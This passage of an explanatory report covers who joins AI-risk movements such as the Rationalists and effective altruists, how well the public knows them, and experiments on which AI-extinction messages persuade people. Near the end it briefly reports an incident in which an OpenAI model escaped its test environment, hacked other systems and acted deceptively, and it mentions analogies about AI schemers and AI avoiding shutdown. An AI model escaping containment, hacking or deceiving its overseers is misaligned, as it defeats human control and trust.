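All of these surveys depend on who chooses to answer. The number of people who answered LessWrong's census halved between 2023 and 2024. Of the 2024 respondents, 27% had written a post that made the site's front page, and Screwtape did not believe the share was that high among ordinary users. The team behind the EA Survey suspects that it also misses people who are less involved. Nobody can correct for this because the true make-up of both communities is unknown. The profile probably fits regulars better than the far larger number of people who read an article now and then.

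### How well the public knows them

No survey seems to have asked the public what it thinks of the Rationalists by name. The nearest evidence is about effective altruism and suggests that hardly anyone outside these circles has heard of them.

The first wave of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey covered 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. The researchers estimated that 12% of Americans would say they had heard of effective altruism, but that 8% would say the same of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. So they asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. Only 1–2% of adults could give an answer that touched on its main ideas, and fewer than 1% could explain it clearly.

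Rethink Priorities surveyed a second wave of about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025 and found no change. About as many people said they had heard of Nick Bostrom, whose book brought the worry to a wide readership, as said they had heard of a person the researchers had invented. By comparison, 62% had heard of OpenAI and 18% of Sam Altman. Awareness is much higher in some places that matter to the field. *Pulse 2024* mentions separate work at elite American universities, where awareness could average over 10%.

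The danger is better known than the people who warn about it. In the title of a December 2025 LessWrong post, Otto Barten put the share of Americans aware of existential risk from AI at 24%. Someone can evidently pick up the worry from a film, a podcast or the news without ever learning that a movement exists.

People who know about effective altruism mostly like it. In the second wave, 65–70% of them felt positive and 20–28% negative, but they were only 1–2% of the sample, or about 50 to 110 people. Some of the dislike comes from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly promoted effective altruism. In the first wave, nine people alluded to FTX when they explained the term. All nine felt negative about effective altruism, and they made up more than half of those who felt that way.

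The researchers also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it, and in the second wave 57% reacted positively and 7% negatively. These results are a poor guide to how they would react to a Rationalist, because the description was mostly about comparing charities. It gave AI as one example of a long-term risk and didn't mention extinction or a ban.

Republicans were less positive than Democrats. The share of Republicans with a positive view fell from 59% to 50% between the waves, while the share of Democrats fell from 73% to 67%. Both waves came before the White House set "Americanism" against effective altruism in autumn 2026, so the gap may have widened since.

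### What draws people in

Many people come to the cause through reading that has little to do with AI. In the LessWrong census, 22% had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a boy who applies scientific reasoning to magic, 17% through Alexander's blogs, and 13% through friends. Eight of the 42 newest members had found the site through Yudkowsky's story, even though he finished it about ten years before the census. These readers probably liked the way of thinking before they encountered the fear of AI catastrophe.

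Effective altruists report something similar. According to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, an analysis of an earlier survey, respondents tended to say that the movement's abstract principles had mattered more to them than its specific causes. But almost a third thought they would more likely have stayed away if the movement had ignored the causes they cared about.

A liking for abstract argument also goes along with concern about AI in particular. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risks a top or near-top priority. Ratings were higher among people who accept longtermism and who would support a project with a low chance of success if the benefit were large enough, and lower among people who defer to mainstream experts. That fits the case for acting on AI risk, which rests on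 reasoning about a disaster that has not happened. The influence could also run the other way, since people convinced by the argument may lose faith in experts who dismiss it.

People who enjoy working with probabilities aren't necessarily good at estimating them. Respondents to the LessWrong census guessed the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo, then estimated the chance that their guess was within 10% of the truth. On average they put that chance at about 20%, but none of the 241 with a usable answer was that close. Another test used two political predictions, one about Donald Trump's tariffs and one about government spending cuts. One group put the chance of the cuts at 23%, while a second group put the chance of both the cuts and the tariffs at 26%, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The difference is small enough to be luck, and Screwtape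 admits that the Tokyo question was a bad one. The results aren't damning, but they give outsiders no reason to trust the community's estimates of the chance of extinction.

#### Working with the technology

Polls of the public show almost no difference in worry about AI between people who have worked in the technology industry and everyone else, even though programmers see AI improve at their own job and might naturally worry sooner. Among LessWrong respondents, 59% used language models at least daily, but half had been in the community for five years or more. That half joined well before ChatGPT came out, so impressive machines can't be what first attracted them.

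Working on the most advanced models seems to make people expect upheaval without making them join the cause. The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed many researchers at the leading companies off the record. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that she asks each researcher what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them had none, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. She said they keep building AI anyway, some because they are optimists, some because they think nothing can stop the technology, and some because they want to secure their own future before others lose theirs.

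A few of the people Sun met in the industry don't share the assumption that humans should stay in charge. At one conference workshop, a man told her that he worried more about humans staying in control: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the companies, but someone who holds it could follow all four steps of the loss-of-control argument and see nothing to prevent.

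#### Wanting to do good

Moral ambition better explains why effective altruists join the cause than why alignment researchers do. In the 2024 EA Survey, a quarter of effective altruists were vegan and another fifth vegetarian, and 29% said their main way of doing good was to work on an important problem full time. In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists scored clearly higher than alignment researchers on compassion, and higher than the general population on agreeableness. Alignment researchers did not score higher than the general population on agreeableness, and they cared more about personal liberty than effective altruists did.

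Both groups also scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions strongly. AE Studio suggests this may be part of what draws people to such causes, but people who spend their days thinking about catastrophe could also become more anxious as a result. The comparison figures come from a different study, so differences between the samples may explain some of the gap.

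Not everyone who wants to do good prioritizes AI risk. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising, but predicted that their fellow members would put AI first. In the EA Survey, AI was slightly ahead as respondents' single top cause. The two results can both be right, because AE Studio asked how promising each cause was and the EA Survey asked how many resources each deserved. AE Studio also noted that the movement's funding matches the prediction more closely than it matches the members' own ratings. The largest funders are more devoted to AI than the members are, so outsiders may overestimate how much the members favor it.

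#### Friends and careers

Most LessWrong users know the community mainly through its website. In the census, 65% had never been to a meetup, and only 9% had been in a relationship with someone they met through the community. The community is a much bigger part of life for the people at its centre, who also worry most about AI. Ballan reports that involvement in effective altruism predicts people's priorities far better than age, sex or any other demographic trait, and that the most involved people rate AI risks higher.

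People who fear AI may get more involved because the movement offers them something to do about it, or people in the movement may adopt the priorities of those they spend time with. Both probably happen, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate them. Some alignment researchers are uneasy about the second possibility. In written answers to AE Studio, they described their field as small, insular and too influenced by a few leading thinkers.

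About one in eight LessWrong respondents had found a job or an employee through the community. Among highly involved effective altruists, 42% said full-time work on an important problem was their main way of doing good, compared with 12% of the less involved. People whose salary depends on a cause have a motive to keep believing in it, but money is less of a motive to start, because people with the skills for alignment research could usually earn more by making AI more capable.

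Concern for status also deters people from joining the cause. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where it suggests a timid person who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. People earn more admiration by founding a provocative company such as Mechanize, a start-up that promises to automate all human labour. Sun thinks this steers impressionable young people away from careful work, although technical safety research has suffered less because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have spoken up for it.

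Personal accounts usually mix several of these motives. Kelsey Piper came through the fan fiction and found people to live with, while Mike Blume found company, a purpose and a career. Journalists tend to find people with a good story to tell, so such accounts may not be typical.

#### Who drops out

There is less evidence about people who leave. The EA Survey had about 40% fewer respondents in 2024 than in 2022, and one reader suspected that left-wingers had left because of the movement's scandals. The survey's team checked by looking for the same individuals in both years. Of the people on the left in 2022, 77% did not reappear, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 85% of the few on the right. Many of them may have skipped the 2024 survey without leaving the movement. More than a quarter of the left-wingers who returned now placed themselves on the centre-left, so the movement's politics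 shifted partly because members changed their minds.

The emphasis on AI drives some people away. Among effective altruists who were dissatisfied with the movement, 16% complained that it focused too much on AI and other existential risks. Someone who joined to fight malaria may feel that the movement's priorities have changed.

### Allies who came for other reasons

In 2025 and 2026 the Rationalists gained allies from outside their own movement. Sun has followed a growing American coalition against AI whose members have different complaints. Labour unions fear for jobs, social conservatives are alarmed by AI companions, environmentalists are fighting data centres, and defenders of states' rights want to stop the federal government from overriding state laws on AI. Many of them share a distrust of concentrated corporate power.

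Few of these complaints depend on beliefs about superintelligence. A union can demand limits on automation while thinking that today's chatbots are overrated. A parents' group can want companion apps kept away from children without having a view on whether AI will cause extinction, and someone who objects to a data centre's water use would object just as much if its machines were harmless. These groups share some of the Rationalists' demands, mainly for slower development and more regulation, without relying on their argument.

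Populists come closer to the Rationalist view. Senator Bernie Sanders, who endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning, seems to accept at least its conclusion. Steve Bannon's call for people to stay in charge of AI commits him to less. Ordinary supporters tend to mention extinction as one of several worries. Sun says that people will admit ChatGPT helps them write emails faster, but that this seems a bad trade for something that "might take my job and kill us all".

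Religious leaders are also hard to place, because they can support the same demands as Rationalists for different reasons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed it, as did Bannon. The statement mentions extinction alongside the loss of livelihoods, freedom and dignity, so a friar could sign it out of concern for human dignity without sharing the Rationalists' fear of extinction.

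Sun argues that the anger is widespread because people have nowhere to take their complaints. When factories automated in the twentieth century, she says, many of their workers belonged to unions, which could bargain for safer workplaces and a share of the gains. Most office workers today have no union, know nobody at an AI company and have seen politicians do very little. They protest against data centres and boo speakers at graduations because those are the forms of pressure available to them. She sees the firebombing of Altman's house, and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre, as extreme expressions of the same frustration.

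### Whether the wider coalition helps

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether these allies are an advantage. Those in favour can point to surveys of their own movement, which show that it is mostly male, irreligious and left of centre, with almost no conservatives. Such a movement will struggle to persuade a Republican senator or a congregation in Ohio. Unions and churches already have members who trust them. The public's ignorance of effective altruism also matters less if the warning comes from somebody else.

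Politicians have begun to respond to that pressure. When Sun visited Washington in February 2026, she saw policymakers dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", machines that only repeat patterns in text. When she returned in March, they were scrambling for ideas because their constituents were worried. She now thinks the demand for proposals exceeds the supply. On this view, specialists can write careful rules to meet the demand that the coalition creates.

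The opposing view is that the anger will be directed at the wrong things. Sun herself sees a real danger of this and doesn't consider data-centre protests the smartest way to make AI safer. Blocking a data centre may only move it to another state or country. Allies who joined for other reasons can also leave once they get what they want. If a company promised to protect its workers' jobs and a city's water supply, the union and the environmentalists could stop protesting while the company kept working towards superintelligence.

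The allies may not want the same future either. Sun finds that many AI researchers in San Francisco look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, while most Americans want to work and many don't want to live forever. Many Rationalists share the researchers' hopes, but a union probably wouldn't call even the happier ending of *AI 2027* a victory, since most people in it have no jobs.

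## Experiments: which messages change minds

Campaigners who want allies outside the Rationalist community have to decide how much to say about extinction. Polls are of limited help because they show what people think but not why. In an experiment, researchers assign people at random to read different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages caused the difference. Much of the research on extinction messages is weaker because it compares people's answers before and after a message, with no group that read something else.

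### Extinction headlines and the distraction hypothesis

The editors of *Nature* had complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether it distracts readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods for each one so that they couldn't pick a convenient test afterwards.

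The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

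In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is 7% of the scale's range, a modest change after a very short read. In Study 3, the increase was 0.25 points. But participants were rating how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, so someone who believed that AI could wipe out humanity might give a high rating even if they were confident that it wouldn't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much impact it would have.

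If the distraction hypothesis were right, people who had just read about extinction should have been less concerned about present harms than people who had read nothing. The table shows how much higher or lower the extinction readers rated those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
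| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences go against the hypothesis, although only the 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly larger than chance would produce. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where readers of extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less. On its own, a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four will usually look significant even if no headline has any effect. After they corrected for this, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

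Study 3 tested this borderline result again with more participants. Each of them rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, which should give a steadier measure. The fall did not reappear, so it was most likely a fluke. The headlines might have had an effect only in Britain, since half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

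In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi concludes that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right for readers, at least just after they have read a few headlines. But *Nature*'s editors were worried mainly about legislators' limited time and about who gets heard, and these experiments can't test either concern.

### Longer warnings

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In the experiment with film images, a one-sentence warning hardly changed support for AI. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, about 3,000 Americans read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. The risk article lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the benefit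 article raised them. It also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the benefit article didn't reduce it.

The risk article covered problems such as errors, surveillance and pupils who no longer learn to write, so the result is only weak evidence about warnings of extinction. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which may make the comparison slightly uneven because the control group had no article to skim.

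*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used texts closer to what Rationalists write. In the experiment, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published pieces on catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Surprisingly, it was unclear whether they had also become more worried about losing control of AI. Perhaps a frightening article can lower people's opinion of AI in general without strengthening their belief in the particular danger it describes.

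The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change in opinion than no change. The factor for AI's effect on society was 147,324, so opinions almost certainly changed, though not necessarily by much. Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers after the packet only with their earlier ones. They also asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after, which may have affected both results.

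The packet was a side test. The main experiment, with 718 other people, found that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", made little difference. A campaigner who writes that an AI "wants" to avoid shutdown may annoy critics, but the verb probably won't frighten many readers.

Other researchers have tested arguments instead of news. Noah Wilson, who favours a public information campaign, ran a pilot study with a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. It used an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. After reading the explainer, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation.

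*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes a casual survey in which Americans read arguments for AI risk. According to Pulse Augur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, the answer format (typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button) affected both people's first estimate and how far they moved from it. If so, a shift of a few points in anyone's stated chance of extinction deserves little weight.

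### A message that reassures people

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, wanted people to think less about a machine takeover and more about biased data. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read this.

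The evidence is thinner than the project's size suggests. FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 adults, but those experiments tested messages about bias, and none mentioned extinction. The evidence for the reassuring effect comes mainly from the interviews and from focus groups with 36 people in August 2023. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21% said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI. AI systems also did far less on their own in 2023 than they do now, and saying that AI "finds patterns in data" may be less convincing to someone who has watched it operate a computer for an afternoon.

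If the effect is real, it suggests that many people who fear a takeover imagine a conscious machine like Skynet. A Rationalist would call the reassurance false comfort, because the loss-of-control argument, which the reassured participants did not hear, applies equally to a machine that isn't conscious.

### A talk at Harvard

Most experiments give people a few minutes with a message. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after an hour-long event on the subject. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

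The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of the 89 listeners, 54 gave the same answer both times. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean is a better measure of how far the audience moved, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those ranges. A few people crossing a boundary could therefore move the median by 20 points.

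| Familiarity with the argument before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most, although they had started out about the same as everyone else's. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But the fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. The survey also didn't ask about familiarity until after the talk, and hearing many new arguments might have made people more inclined to say they had known little.

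The study had no control group, and nobody heard a different speaker. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after an hour with a good sceptic. The audience had also chosen to hear about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was the speaker, the president of MIRI, and an author of both the book and the study.

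The talk also increased the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, from 73% to 85%. However, participants only had to say how much they agreed with the statement, not rank AI against other issues.

### Which messages people would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues made people choose between messages about AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

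Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on the risks of AI. One of the others works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the other for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers want strong regulation and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had good reason to hope that such warnings would work on others, which makes their result somewhat more credible. But the result also supports the campaign strategy they were arguing for.

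#### How the ranking works

The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four of the 18 messages, and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide the result by the number of times people saw it.

Suppose Anna and Tom each see one screen, and we somehow know how strongly each message makes them want to act, from 0 to 10.

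| Message about | Anna's motivation | Tom's motivation | What both choose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 4 | Most compelling | +1 |
| Children | 8 | 3 | Neither | 0 |
| Weapons | 7 | 2 | Neither | 0 |
| Extinction | 6 | 1 | Least compelling | −1 |

MaxDiff shows the order of the messages and the relative distance between them, but not whether any of them is strong enough to make someone act. Anna might well sign a petition about extinction and Tom would probably sign nothing, yet their answers are identical. Each screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores always balance out, and one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to protest.

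The method doesn't measure belief either. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone may still pick the message about jobs, because he can imagine a law that would protect his job. The survey also recorded what people found compelling, not what they did afterward. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a lot about AI and jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead fewer people to petition than its score suggests.

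Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. A single message can matter a lot, as the mental health theme did badly largely because people disliked one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

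Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, even though both are about mass death. Perhaps people take a catastrophe more seriously when it involves a familiar weapon and a human enemy. That would fit the polls in which more Americans feared people using AI than AI acting alone.

#### Why extinction might be a weak message

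Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. First, people avoid reminders of their own death and cling to their existing views when they get one. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a story like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, feels unrealistic. Third, people engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

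These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers admit they have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Nuclear war doesn't fit the first and third well. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion and policy, which they say happened because many people alive then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Few people have those memories now, but Americans still put nuclear war first when pollsters ask what might end humanity.

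For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 why they disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% that AI wouldn't cause extinction and 22% that it wasn't a threat yet. Many objected to the statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, which was presumably meant to show how serious the danger was. Only 3% dismissed the fear as science fiction, so the ridicule that Rationalists expect from the Skynet comparison seems to be rare.

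These answers don't rule out the first barrier, because people who avoid thinking about their own death are unlikely to say so on a survey. But believing that climate change is more urgent is enough to explain why someone would rank extinction from AI low.

#### Whom campaigners might reach

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people most likely to respond to a campaign. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They used 15 questions about AI and the world to sort respondents into 20 groups, and recommended two of them as targets for a campaign.

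"Tech-Positive Urbanites" are well educated, use AI a lot and often join protests. They are twice as likely as the average person to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are somewhat older, wealthier and more progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs, but they worry about future generations and already sign petitions on other causes. The researchers estimate that the five countries have about 20 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31 million World Guardians.

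The researchers selected these groups partly because their members were already active, so their readiness to act is not a separate finding. The message test was a different survey that didn't sort people into these groups. World Guardians sound as if they might respond to a warning about humanity's survival, but nobody has tested this.

### Extinction talk after September 2026

In a November 2025 paper, Trippenbach and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public. They suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message. Less than a year later, Coxon's warning had spread far beyond technology news, and most Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

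More people also began to name AI as a threat without prompting. For *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026. The Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, calls the method rough. But with about 300 people in a survey, chance would not easily produce a ten-point rise, and leading questions can't explain it.

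So the idea that most people can't take in the message looks wrong, but the ranking of messages is harder to refute with polls. Trippenbach and colleagues already knew that about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, and they argued that this concern was having no effect. Jain found the same gap in the early summer of 2026, when far more voters expected extinction than put AI among their top two issues. People could be very concerned in September and still find jobs and children better reasons to sign a petition. Finding out would require running the message test again, which nobody seems to have done.

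The September alarm also came soon after AI models had broken out of test environments, so warnings of extinction may be more persuasive when people have just seen something go wrong.

### Who gives the warning

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning of extinction and varied only whether it came from a Rationalist, a university scientist or a company employee. Nor does anyone seem to have tested whether calling the speaker a "doomer" makes people dismiss the warning. Neither test would be difficult, since researchers have already attributed claims about AI's environmental impact to either a scientist or a journalist at random. Without such evidence, safety groups are guessing which messengers will work. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes them recruiting creators whose usual subjects include romance novels and climate change.

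The closest evidence comes from focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, in July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

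For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, whereas in July it had sounded like conjecture.

Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the improvement can't be credited to the incident alone. One change was to admit that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *2001*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and the script still persuaded them. This modestly supports skluug's advice to accept the comparison with Skynet instead of denying it.

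In an older study, from April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory compared seven real news articles and videos. It showed each of them to 50 Americans and asked, before and after, how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how concerned they were, from 0 to 10. The results are on the EA Forum.

| Item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern |
|---|---|---|
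| *Time*, Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with the psychologist Gary Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *The Economist*, on how to stop AI going rogue | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| *Time*, article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |
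| Fox News, article on a warning from an AI "godfather" | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But the items differed in much more than their publisher, and the two from *Time* had quite different effects on people's estimates. The article by Barten, who runs the Observatory, came joint last on that measure. With 50 people per item and no control group, several of these differences could be due to chance.

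Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the bluntest of the seven and raised estimates the most, although many people in AI safety worry that he puts the public off. Few participants can have known who he was in 2023, and calling him a Rationalist would probably have meant nothing to them. The label "doomer" is easier to understand, so it might put more people off, though the label "killer robots" made no significant difference overall in the experiment on autonomous weapons.

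### Belief and action

These results are compatible, because people can believe in a danger without acting on it. A mother who reads that AI could wipe out humanity might raise her estimate of the chance from 5% to 10%. If she then got two petitions, one against extinction and one against chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, she might sign the second, because she can picture the harm, it could happen this year, and she knows what the petition would change. Hoes and Gilardi would count her as persuaded by the extinction headline, but her answers in a MaxDiff survey would help put extinction last.

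Hoes and Gilardi's data fit this account. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely, although they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact. Most people see extinction as a terrible outcome that probably won't happen soon, and such outcomes rarely move people to act.

Some campaigners conclude that they should start with present harms and then move on to catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls worries such as jobs a possible gateway to concern about extinction. Engagious expected this to work too, and its first script moved from present harms to future ones. Participants found the warnings about jobs and children credible, but they found catastrophe plausible only after they heard about the Hugging Face incident.

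In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, a LessWrong post, Soares argues that advocates should state the danger plainly, and that they do damage when they say only that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention while privately thinking the chance is large. The experiments show that plain speaking is weaker than other appeals when people have to choose between them, but none of them shows that it backfires.

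The better approach depends on what a campaigner wants. Participants in the Engagious groups supported all six policies they heard about, including safety tests and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone who wants those rules can campaign without mentioning extinction. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, which is hard to justify to someone worried only about layoffs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules prompted by everyday harms, such as independent audits, will later help prevent catastrophes too. They concede that such a campaign could end with age limits for chatbots, which might satisfy parents but would not reduce the danger MIRI describes.
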